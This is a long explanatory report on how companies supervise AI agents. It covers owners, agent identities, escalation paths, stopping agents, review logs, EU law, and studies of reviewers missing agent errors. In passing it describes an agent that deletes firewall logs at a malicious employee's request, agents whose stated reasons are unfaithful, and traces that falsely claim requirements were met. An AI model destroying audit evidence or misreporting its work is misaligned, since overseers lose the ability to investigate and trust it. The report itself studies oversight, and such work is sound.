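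At the retailer, the owner might be the head of customer service. Payments engineers would maintain the $50 cap, security staff would control the agent's access, and customer-service employees would review its work. It makes sense to keep the owner's job separate from the controls, because she wants short queues and might lift the cap after a bad week of complaints if she could. The engineers could keep the cap working all month while the agent paid thousands of undeserved $40 refunds. The owner would have to answer for those refunds, since the engineers neither know the returns policy nor have the authority to change it.

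A company should appoint the owner before anything goes wrong, because afterwards it may be impossible to establish who or what caused the error. ASD's ACSC describes several agents that together wrongly approve a payment. Each made a small part of the decision and their logs are fragmented, so nobody can tell which component was at fault. The owner would still have to explain the loss, repay whoever suffered it and decide whether the agents may keep running.

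An owner can answer only for actions she can trace to her agent, so the agent needs its own identity. Suppose the retailer saves time by letting the refund agent log in with the account of an employee called Anna. The payment records show that Anna issued 400 refunds in a day. The payment system can't apply a $50 limit to the agent and a $500 limit to Anna, because both use the same account. If the agent goes wrong, the retailer can't lock it out without locking Anna out too. Anyone who takes control of the agent can do whatever Anna can do, and the records will look normal.

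ASD's ACSC wants every agent to have its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a central register, and wants organisations to deny access to any agent not on the register. IMDA adds that a company should record whether an agent is acting independently or for a particular user, and that nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. For example, a team leader who can approve refunds up to $500 could not authorise an agent to pay $1,000. But IMDA would allow a company to tie an agent's identity to a department instead of a person. That is enough for keeping records, but it leaves an employee who finds a problem with no particular person to call.

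### Which cases leave the agent, and where they go

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, and for anything else a user chooses to add, such as purchases above a certain price. Its examples of irreversible actions include making a payment, so a strict reading would require an employee to approve every refund. But the framework also describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount, as the retailer's agent does. In setting its limit at $50, the company judged that it could afford to lose a payment of that size if it can't get the money back.

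Unusual behaviour is harder to define. IMDA gives the example of an agent that selects a delivery route twice as long as the median. The retailer might hold any refund to a customer who has already had three that month, and any case in which the courier's record contradicts the customer's account. It can program these checks into the payment system, so they work whether or not the agent notices anything odd. The agent should also stop and ask when it is uncertain, which ASD's ACSC recommends as the default. But a company can't rely on this alone, because an agent may be wrong without registering uncertainty.

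Each extra trigger takes up someone's time. If 5% of the agent's 400 daily requests go to an employee and each takes six minutes, she spends two hours a day on them. If cautious managers add triggers until 25% go to her, she has ten hours of work a day, and she will either build up a backlog or start approving cases at a glance. The form of each request also affects her workload. IMDA wants requests to be short and to make the risk clear, and it wants reviewers to justify high-risk decisions in writing. The Chinese technology company Tencent, for example, has its coding assistant explain complex commands in plain language before a person approves them.

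The guidance has little detail on how quickly a person should respond, so the retailer has to set its own time limits. It might allow four working hours for an ordinary case and 15 minutes for signs of fraud. If the employee on the rota doesn't answer in time, the case passes to her deputy and then to the owner, and the refund remains unpaid in the meantime. IMDA recommends refusing an action by default when human supervisors are unreachable or when no approval policy covers it. For a refund, this means the customer waits a day or two. Refusing by default would be a poor choice for an agent that reorders medicine for a hospital, where doing nothing can also cause harm, so a company has to choose the default for each task.

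The person who receives a serious case also needs the power to stop the agent. Suppose an employee notices on Saturday morning that the agent is paying 5% of refunds wrongly, but only her manager can stop it, and he is away until Monday. The delay could cost the retailer up to $2,000 with a $50 refund limit, or up to $40,000 with a $1,000 limit. The retailer could let anyone on the rota stop payments but let only the owner restart them. Some employees will stop the agent unnecessarily, but a false alarm only adds a few hours of manual work.

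Security staff must be able to stop the agent without its cooperation. If the agent has its own identity, they can withdraw its access, and the payment system will reject whatever it tries next. IMDA proposes matching the response to the severity of the alert, from a scheduled review to a temporary halt or complete termination. Staff could, for example, remove the refund agent's power to pay but let it continue drafting replies.

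A company cannot stop an agent that runs on another company's systems. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems that one organisation governs from those that several organisations share under agreed rules. No member of a shared system can control all of it. For example, if a courier's agent starts sending a retailer false delivery records, the retailer can suspend its own refunds but has to ask the courier to fix the fault. The retailer's escalation path should therefore include a contact at the courier.

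The escalation path also has to include a way back to normal work. For a single case, the employee decides, the customer gets an answer, and the decision goes into the log so that others can learn from it. To restart an agent that someone has stopped, staff need to find the cause of the problem, or at least identify which refunds it affects, and rerun the cases that failed. ASD's ACSC recommends keeping earlier versions so that a company can return to one that behaved well. If the repair changes the agent, IMDA would allow a light review for a reworded instruction but require a full one for a new model or a change in autonomy. The owner then decides whether to restart the agent, and with what limit.

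### What the agent did and what people learned

An agent's trace shows what the agent did, but a person has to judge whether it acted correctly, and she records that judgement in the company's review log. An investigator can use a good trace, which includes the agent's stated reasons, to establish that the agent looked up an order at 14:02, received a delivery status and paid $34. She can't establish from the trace whether the customer deserved the $34, because an agent that misapplies the returns policy leaves the same orderly record as one that applies it correctly.

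Most of the official advice on record-keeping concerns the trace. IMDA advises companies to decide what they need the records for, prioritise risky actions such as payments, and make sure that nobody can delete the record of a failure. ASD's ACSC says that agents should not be able to alter logs and that a person should approve any request to delete them. It gives the example of an agent with broad access that installs security updates. A malicious employee asks the agent to apply an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, destroying the evidence.

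Traces can also be too long to read. ASD's ACSC warns that they are so repetitive that it is hard to find anything important. IMDA cautions that the agent's stated reasons may not faithfully explain why it acted. These reasons are still worth keeping as clues, but what a tool returned to the agent is firmer evidence than the agent's explanation of what it did next.

Neither document prescribes a format for the human record. The retailer's reviewers might write the following entry about the refund agent while it pays refunds of up to $50 on its own.

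| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and reviewer | 15 September 2026, J. Hughes |
| Reason for the check | One overpayment on an order sent in two parcels, found in the previous week's random sample of 100 requests |
| What I checked | Requests from 7–13 September: all 56 about orders sent in two parcels, and 100 chosen at random from the other 2,744 |
| What I found | Two-parcel orders: 7 of 56 wrong. The agent refunded the whole order each time, although one parcel had arrived. Total overpaid: $203. Other requests: 1 of 100 wrong, with no connection to these |
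| Cause | In all seven traces, the order system returned the status of the later parcel only. The agent treated the whole order as missing |
| Why we missed it | A random sample of 100 contains only about two such orders |
| What it could have cost | At a $1,000 limit, the same fault could refund a whole furniture order after most of it had arrived |
| Decision | M. Petersen (owner) approved the change below on 15 September. The payments team will apply it on 16 September |
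| Follow-up | Hughes will check every two-parcel order from 21–27 September |
| Rule changed | Old rule: the agent pays refunds of up to $50. New rule: the agent pays refunds of up to $50, except on orders sent in more than one parcel. The payment system holds those until an employee approves them |

The entry gives the number of requests Hughes checked as well as the number of errors, because seven errors would be far more worrying in a check of 56 requests than in a check of 5,600. Reviewers should also make an entry when they find no errors, so that others can later tell a week without errors from a week when nobody checked.

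Hughes also explains why the usual check had failed. If the agent gets 12% of two-parcel orders wrong, a random sample of 100 requests will include such an error in only about one week in five. The retailer was somewhat lucky to find the problem when it did, and it now knows that rare types of order need their own sample. Hughes estimates what the fault could have cost at a higher limit and so treats the $203 loss as a near miss, which people rarely do with small sums.

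The new rule sends about eight more refunds a day to employees, and the follow-up check then tests whether the change worked. An entry that only led to a reminder to be careful with two-parcel orders would have changed very little.

### When to relax approvals

As the log records more repaired faults, the owner will ask whether the agent still needs so many approvals. A consensus report from July 2026 allows more room to relax them than the six cyber agencies' guidance does. The report followed a meeting that Singapore organised for AI researchers, developers and officials, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. They consider it impossible to approve every action once agents carry out long chains of actions. They would instead combine approvals at important points with live monitoring, batch reviews and help from other AI systems. An agent would need fewer approvals once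 it had demonstrated its reliability.

Both groups would let an agent gain autonomy gradually, taking account of risk and reversibility, but they differ on how far that autonomy may grow. The cyber agencies would not accept a good year with a $50 refund limit as grounds for a $1,000 limit unless refunds of that size were themselves low-risk. Under the consensus principle, the good year would be a reason to require fewer approvals at the higher limit, although the contributors would still weigh the size and reversibility of the payments.

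How much weight an agent's good year deserves depends on who judged it good. Reviewers may make few corrections because the agent is reliable or because they are careless, which is why IMDA tells companies to monitor how often people override an agent.

IMDA also suggests measuring how long reviewers take, since very quick decisions may indicate fatigue or automation bias. If the typical review has fallen from 60 seconds to nine, the owner has reason to worry, although experienced people do work faster. Another suggestion is to look for reviewers whose decisions differ from everyone else's. This needs care, because an employee who rejects five times as many drafts as her colleagues may be the only one reading them carefully. A manager can use these figures to decide where to look, but to learn whether the approvals were correct, someone else has to recheck a sample without knowing what the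 first reviewer decided.

The consensus report acknowledges that the evidence is thin. Its research priorities include how oversight changes after deployment and where risk-management practices work in real use. Relaxing approvals when an agent has proved reliable is a reasonable principle, but until someone does that research, there is no tested method for deciding when an agent has reached that point.

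### What the law requires

Some companies will have to follow part of this advice by law. Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The organisations must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control them.

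These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The National Law Review, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. An agent that screens job applicants would fall under the earlier date, but one that refunds ordinary purchases probably isn't high-risk.

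Article 26 therefore covers the trace and the competence of the reviewers. It does not require a review log like the one Hughes kept, or a single person responsible for the outcome. Some financial regulators do want a named individual. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, in its 2023 supervisory statement on model risk management, expects the banks it covers to make a senior manager responsible for their overall framework for managing models, which can include AI. That manager may be responsible for hundreds of models and is unlikely to know that one agent misreads orders sent in two parcels, so the bank still needs someone closer to the work who does.

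## Experiments: how well people catch agents' errors

In an experiment, researchers can count the errors people miss, because they plant the errors themselves or choose tasks with known answers. A review log might record that someone checked 100 refunds and found one error, but not how many she missed. In the main experiments on agents so far, participants missed roughly a third to two-thirds of the errors, even though they knew their job was to check the work.

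### Defects that pass the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The researchers controlled the agent's output so that its code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious defect in two and had a silent defect in two. Each obvious defect made the automatic checks fail and came with a comment that pointed to the problem. Each silent defect broke one of the written requirements but passed the checks. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

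Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results (39%). In one task, the agent had to work out what each club member owed, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose this fault. But anyone who entered a $40 charge and a $40 refund for the same member would have seen a balance of $40 instead of zero.

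The researchers traced how far each participant got:

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a specific fault, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
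| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never obtained evidence that could have exposed the defect. The paper overstates this when it concludes that participants never produced such evidence, since they did in 35 of the 71 tasks. Five of the participants who did produce it looked at plainly wrong output and did not realise what it meant.

As a general check, participants commonly asked the agent to review its own work. One participant copied the instructions into the chat and told the agent to handle unusual cases. Another had the agent write tests and then ran them. Such tests can work if the person understands what they cover, but an agent that has misread a requirement may write tests that repeat the mistake.

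### Feeling careful and being careful

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is a person's own view of how carefully and successfully they checked, which the researchers measured with ratings of confidence and thoroughness from 1 to 5. Behavioural oversight is the visible steps the person took to gather evidence, such as reading the code, reopening the requirements or running a test. Effective oversight means the person found the defect and fixed it.

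Participants went beyond the compulsory check in 92% of the silent-defect tasks but fixed the defect in only 39%. When they failed to fix it, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 79% of cases. Confidence also varied little with the difficulty of the task. Nine of 12 participants caught the missing refunds, and their group's average confidence was 4.5. Only one of 12 caught a timetable defect, in which the code merged two classes because one ended just as the next began. The average confidence on that task was 4.1.

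Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, but only for comparing one person's reviews with each other. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they caught. People who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than people who gave themselves low ones. A manager could therefore learn something when a reviewer who usually reports careful checks reports a hasty one, but the ratings are not a sound basis for ranking reviewers. Even the comparison within one person has a weakness, because finding a defect may itself make people feel they were thorough.

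There is some support for timing reviews, as IMDA suggests. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the gap may be time spent repairing the code, so the figures don't show that slower reviewing would catch more defects. Counting clicks and keystrokes would be a poor substitute for timing. Participants who fixed the defect spent 62% of their time without typing, compared with 43% for those who did not, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Data from eye-tracking glasses and a heart-rate watch did not reliably predict who would miss a defect.

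Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. This difference supports Mitchell and colleagues' advice that reviewers should keep doing the underlying task themselves. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which is a problem for the proposal to start small, because it assumes that people supervise agents better with experience. But participants reported their own experience, and they had gained it through ordinary use, in which nobody may have told them which errors they had missed.

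Participants also checked less when they thought little was at stake. One said the tasks felt unimportant and that a serious one would have received more attention. A company that starts with harmless work may therefore see less careful supervision than its staff are capable of.

### Following a long trail of steps

Reviewers can run and test code, but many agents gather information or fill in forms on websites, and reviewers have to work out from a trace whether the result is right. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this problem using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

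The researchers first watched people use the unmodified agent. Participants ran three tasks at once, since people who delegate work usually want to do something else in the meantime. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none arrived at the correct figure.

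The agent displayed its plan, a description of every action, summaries and screenshots, so the information needed to spot errors was often available. Participants found it long and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer and investigated only if something seemed unlikely, an approach that misses plausible wrong answers. One participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping basket and believed the log, although the browser showed two. Another noticed that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

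The researchers then tried three shorter ways to present a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order. A "citation" design explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A "specification" design listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed, such as that a museum visitor would bring no guests. Participants judged whether each answer was correct:

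| Design | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The ranking is tentative because each design was tested on different tasks, and some may have been easier. The participants' explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable or resembled what they would have done. A flowchart makes this mistake easy because it shows that the agent visited the right website but not that it copied the wrong number. But some participants complained that the specification design made it hard to follow how the agent had reached its answer. Participants could always open the full trace, and they did so eight times with the specification design, four times with the flowchart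 and twice with the citation design.

For a final test, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and a click took the reader to the relevant text or screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the original one. In each set, two answers were right and two were wrong.

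Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly (72.9%) with the original interface and 37 (77.1%) with the new one. The paper's breakdown of the results implies that they caught no more errors with the new interface, identifying 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each. The gain came entirely from the correct answers, of which participants rejected two with the original interface and none with the new one.

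It did seem to make people faster and more confident. When participants caught an error, they took 230 seconds on average instead of 271, although with so few people this difference could be chance. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. This was the clearest change in confidence, but the range of plausible effects still extended almost to zero.

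The likely reason is that the researchers wrote the annotations by hand but followed the agent's own account, so the interface showed a green tick even when the trace wrongly claimed that the agent had met a requirement. The new layout therefore made the agent's claims easier to find but no more reliable. Participants also tended to check the parts where correctness was obvious, such as arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. The comparison may understate how much a better layout can help, because participants could use the web freely and many did the task themselves, which would help them equally with either interface.

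People can sometimes supervise an agent successfully without noticing what is wrong. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examined agents that encountered manipulative web designs, such as hidden terms and defaults that favour the seller. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent than when they worked alone, but they reported noticing fewer of the designs. They often avoided trouble by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected. A reviewer at the retailer who halts any odd refund would prevent some losses, but would also interrupt good work and might not be able to tell the owner which rule to change.

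### Misjudging the benefit

People's judgement of how much AI helps them can be as unreliable as their confidence in a check. In the first half of 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects, randomly allowing or forbidding AI tools for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (plausible range 2% to 39%). *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) reports that the programmers believed AI had sped them up.

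The slowdown may not have lasted. In August 2025, METR began a larger follow-up with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, and it reported the results in February (METR, 2026). Tasks took 18% less time with AI among the ten programmers who had taken part before and 4% less among the newcomers, but the uncertainty ranges for both estimates included no effect. METR considers the results unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they did not want to do without it. The experiment therefore missed work on which AI might help most. METR thinks it likely that programmers were faster with AI by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much faster.

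In a later survey, published in May, METR (2026) asked people to estimate how much AI tools multiplied the value of their work, and they gave a median of between 1.4 and 2. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered the earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured. METR gives its staff's low estimates as one reason to doubt the size of the others.

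None of this work measured whether programmers caught an agent's errors, but it is relevant because a company might judge its pilot by asking staff how it went. If experienced people can be wrong about whether a tool saved them time, which they could check against a clock, their impression of how well they supervise it deserves even less weight. Another lesson from the follow-up is that it becomes hard to measure what people can do alone once they refuse to work without an agent. The retailer should therefore record how fast and how accurately its staff handle refunds before it introduces one.

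### Whether practice makes people better supervisors

The proposal to start with low-risk deployments depends on people getting better at supervising agents with practice. To test this properly, researchers would randomly assign some people to supervise an agent on harmless work, with feedback on the errors they missed, and others to do something else. Both groups would then supervise the same agent on harder work. There appear to be no published experiments of this kind, and few similar ones.

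The closest evidence is a by-product of *Looks Fine to Me*. Participants completed three tasks, saw how their solutions had performed and then completed three more. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. They were no more likely to do some extra checking afterwards, since more than 90% had done so from the start. But the share who recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%, and this improvement remained when Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for each task's difficulty.

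The improvement is encouraging, but the feedback may not have caused it. Every participant received feedback, so the study cannot separate its effect from that of an hour of practice or growing used to the software. Participants may also have learned to expect trick questions. One said that failing a task they had felt good about suggested "a trap in the questions", which led them to check more closely. That suspicion would help in the next round but might fade over months of ordinary work. Participants' confidence did not become a better guide to whether they had succeeded.

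The suspicion raised by an obvious failure may fade quickly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but in only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the drop is real, occasional visible mistakes will not keep reviewers alert for long.

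Research on AI advice, in which a system makes a suggestion and a person decides, is older and larger than research on supervising agents. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 74 studies of AI advice in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. An earlier review of the same studies had found that people with AI advice did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Berger and colleagues suspected that participants had little chance to learn. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave such feedback, and none compared people who received it with people who did not.

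Feedback was linked to the largest improvement when the AI also explained its suggestions. When people got explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together scored 0.31 standard deviations below the better of the two alone. When they got both, the pair scored 0.30 above it, though the estimate was uncertain enough that there may have been no gain. The studies differed in other ways, so feedback may not explain the difference. The pattern is consistent with the browser experiment, in which people received a well-organised explanation but never learned which of their judgements were wrong. They became more confident without catching more errors.

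Feedback can also improve results without improving supervision. Where the AI is usually right, people can raise their joint score by learning to defer to it. Berger and colleagues could follow participants case by case in three of the studies, and found that participants learned to side with the better-performing AI when the task gave them informative signals. If the retailer deferred more to an agent that is right 99% of the time, average accuracy would be high, but most of the remaining errors would get through.

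Another approach is to teach people about a model's particular weaknesses. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people whether they would rely on a language model for each of a set of exam questions. The researchers then told them which kinds of question the model did well or badly on, and asked again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting when the model would fail. The study had no control group, it used the same questions both times, and the participants were doctoral students and friends from the researchers' own circle.

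The lessons also misled people on some topics. Correct predictions on machine learning questions fell from 50% to 8%, apparently because participants applied descriptions that did not fit. A reviewer who learns that the refund agent mishandles orders sent in two parcels might similarly start to distrust its work on every order with two items.

Stringham and colleagues use two measures to decide whether a weakness is worth teaching. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall within the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers within the pattern divided by the number of right ones. In Hughes's log entry, the agent got 7 of 56 two-parcel orders wrong, an error ratio of 7 to 49, or 0.14. If the other 2,744 requests had the 1% error rate that her sample suggested, they contained about 27 errors. The two-parcel pattern would then cover 7 of roughly 34 errors, or a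 fifth, and reviewers who knew about it would still have to find the rest by other means. The pattern's error ratio is also below the minimum of 0.5 that Stringham and colleagues used in their own tests, though they accept a lower one where errors are serious.

General training in AI seems less promising. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases, with the option of consulting ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either correct suggestions or suggestions with serious planted errors. Those given the flawed suggestions reasoned significantly worse. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped, but it did not fully protect them from the errors.

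### From single participants to a team

All these experiments lasted about one session, and most had fewer than 50 participants. The tasks were short, and participants were not accountable to customers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues more broadly that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures, and so reveal little about how people supervise AI at work.

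It is hard to say whether the retailer's reviewers would do better or worse than the participants in these experiments. Errors were far more common in the experiments: two-thirds of the coding tasks contained a defect and half of the answers in the final browser test were wrong, whereas the refund agent makes an error in about one in 100 requests. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so the retailer's reviewers might do worse. But they know the returns policy well, see the same kinds of case every day and would have more reason to care about the outcome.

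The participants also worked alone, with no colleague to warn them about known faults, no owner to call and no log to consult. The experiments therefore can't show whether the practices in the official guidance help, and a well-run team might catch many more errors than its members would separately.

Adding a second reviewer would not be enough, however. In the coding experiment, one participant in 12 caught the timetable defect. If two people with the same chance checked the code independently, at least one would catch it only about 16% of the time. For the missing refunds, which nine in 12 caught, at least one would succeed 94% of the time. Adding people helps most with errors that are already easy to see. To catch the timetable defect, someone had to think of testing two classes that share a boundary, and once one person had written that test down, everyone else could run it.

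### What a reviewer should write down

This suggests that the review log should include what fault the reviewer was looking for and whether the check could have revealed it. An entry such as "checked 40 refunds, no errors" records behavioural oversight but leaves out this information, which a later reader needs.

Suppose the retailer's reviewers check 40 refunds for parcels that customers reported missing. The courier's record for each parcel would be better evidence than a note that the agent's account matched the order page every time. The agent took its information from that page, so the two would match even if the page were wrong.

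| Question | Entry that shows only that someone looked | Entry that others can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| What fault were you looking for? | None stated | A refund for a parcel that arrived |
| What evidence would reveal it? | None stated | A courier record showing delivery before the refund |
| Did you obtain that evidence? | "Order page agrees with the agent" | Yes for 36 refunds. The courier had no record for the other 4 |
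| What did you find? | "40 refunds checked, no errors" | 2 of 36 wrong, 4 undecided |

Reviewers should answer the first two questions before they look at the refunds. If they write down in advance that a delivery record means an error, they will find it harder to explain one away later, as five participants in the coding experiment may have done with their evidence. Writing this down also lets a colleague point out cases the planned check would miss, such as a parcel that the courier delivered to the wrong address.

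The entries would show the owner where supervision fails, as the researchers' count did. If reviewers can't name a specific fault, they need a list of past errors and some time to imagine new ones. If they name faults but can't get the evidence, they may need access to the courier's system. If they have the evidence but misread it, they need a second reader or training in the returns policy. Telling reviewers to be more careful would probably achieve little, because nearly everyone in the coding experiment was already doing extra checks.

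No experiment has tested a log of this kind, and a reviewer who looks up every parcel with the courier will get through far fewer refunds in a day. The retailer could require the full log entry only for a sample of refunds that someone audits, and let reviewers handle the rest as they do now.

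## Usage data and interviews: how supervision changes with experience

The experiments lasted about an hour each, too short to show how supervision changes over months of ordinary work. Companies that sell agents can observe these changes because their systems record how customers use the agents. The largest study based on such records is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Anthropic develops the Claude language models and sells Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software.

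The study uses two sets of data. The first is a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as editing a file) by agents that other companies had built on Claude. It covers many industries, but Anthropic could not link calls to each other or see whether someone checked the result later. The second comes from Claude Code, where the researchers could follow whole sessions and compare new users with experienced ones. Claude classified the data, for instance by how complex a task was. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the records, and outsiders can't check them either.

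### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

At the time, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action by default, but users could let it run without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of their sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions did it in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. In Anthropic's data, users with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted around 9%. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it.

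Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy. New users approve every step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, it supports the proposal to start small, because people learned through ordinary use to replace a tedious check with one that takes judgement.

But the users with 750 sessions may differ from those with only a few. The comparison covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start than people who tried it for a week.

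Anthropic suspects that experienced users bring a disproportionate share of the complex tasks, where approving each of several hundred steps is impractical. Among agents built by other companies, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Harder tasks also give an agent more chances to go wrong. Moving to harder tasks could therefore lead to both fewer approvals and more interruptions, even if nobody had become better at supervising.

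Complacency would explain the approvals, but it doesn't seem to explain the increase in interruptions, since a complacent user should interrupt less. However, some of the extra interruptions may be replacing refusals. A user who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing one, but once she has turned off approval requests, she has to interrupt it instead.

### What an interruption count leaves out

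To choose between these explanations, a researcher would need the detection rate, the share of the agent's real errors that people catch. The number of interruptions is a poor substitute, as these invented figures for one user show:

| 1,000 turns | Interruptions | Turns with a serious error | Errors she stopped | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When she is new | 50 | 60 | 45 | 75% |
| Later, if she has learned when to step in | 90 | 100 | 85 | 85% |
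| Later, if she checks less and her tasks are harder | 90 | 200 | 80 | 40% |

Her interruptions rise from 5% to 9% of turns in both later cases. In the second, she lets 120 errors through, compared with 15 when she was new.

Users usually correct an agent after it has finished rather than by interrupting it. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users of Claude Code interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the final code the agent wrote. They corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after it had finished responding to about 46% of prompts.

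Users can object often and still leave errors in the code. They objected about as often when the agent wrote practically all the code as when they shared the writing with it, so a manager who looked only at objection rates would have rated the supervision as equally good. But an automatic scanner found that the agent-written changes introduced 0.47 potential security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for shared work and 0.12 for code that people wrote themselves. Differences between the projects may explain part of the gap.

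The two studies differ on how often the agent asks for help. Anthropic found that, on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found that the agent asked in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. The people and the tasks differed, so both figures may be correct. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments.

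### Whether agents could handle more autonomy

Anthropic also concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls this gap a "deployment overhang". One reason is that the longest turns have become longer. The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile (the length that one turn in 1,000 exceeds) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Because the increase was steady, with no jump at each new model, Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause and that users were probably giving the agent more autonomy as they came to trust it.

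The longest turns became shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this was because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. If changes in users and tasks can shorten the longest turns within weeks, they could also have lengthened them in the autumn.

Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff probably intervened less because the agent had improved and needed less help, though they would also have intervened less if they had stopped looking closely.

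Anthropic treats more interruptions among customers as a sign of active supervision and fewer interventions among staff as a sign of a better agent. Both readings are reasonable because the groups and the measures differ. But a manager who accepted both would be reassured whether interventions rose or fell, so she needs to decide beforehand what change would worry her.

For comparison, the study cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic notes that this measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent runs. The estimate is also for tasks that the model completes only half the time, so someone would still have to check which attempts succeeded. An overhang of this kind concerns what the agent can do, not how well people can supervise it. A retailer's agent might be capable of handling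 $1,000 refunds even if the team supervising it would miss its errors.

### Approving commands and approving plans

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the same approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues warn about, and reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97% for single actions, but reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

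A high approval rate does not prove fatigue, because a careful reviewer would also approve most of a reliable agent's work. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in the same post, in which 1,053 paid testers caught a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time and did worse after answering many requests.

The 39% is harder to interpret. Anthropic takes it as a sign that people examine plans more closely. This is plausible because a plan arrives once and describes the work in terms the user understands. But users can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, whereas they usually have little reason to reject a routine command. The two rates would therefore differ even if users read plans and commands with equal care.

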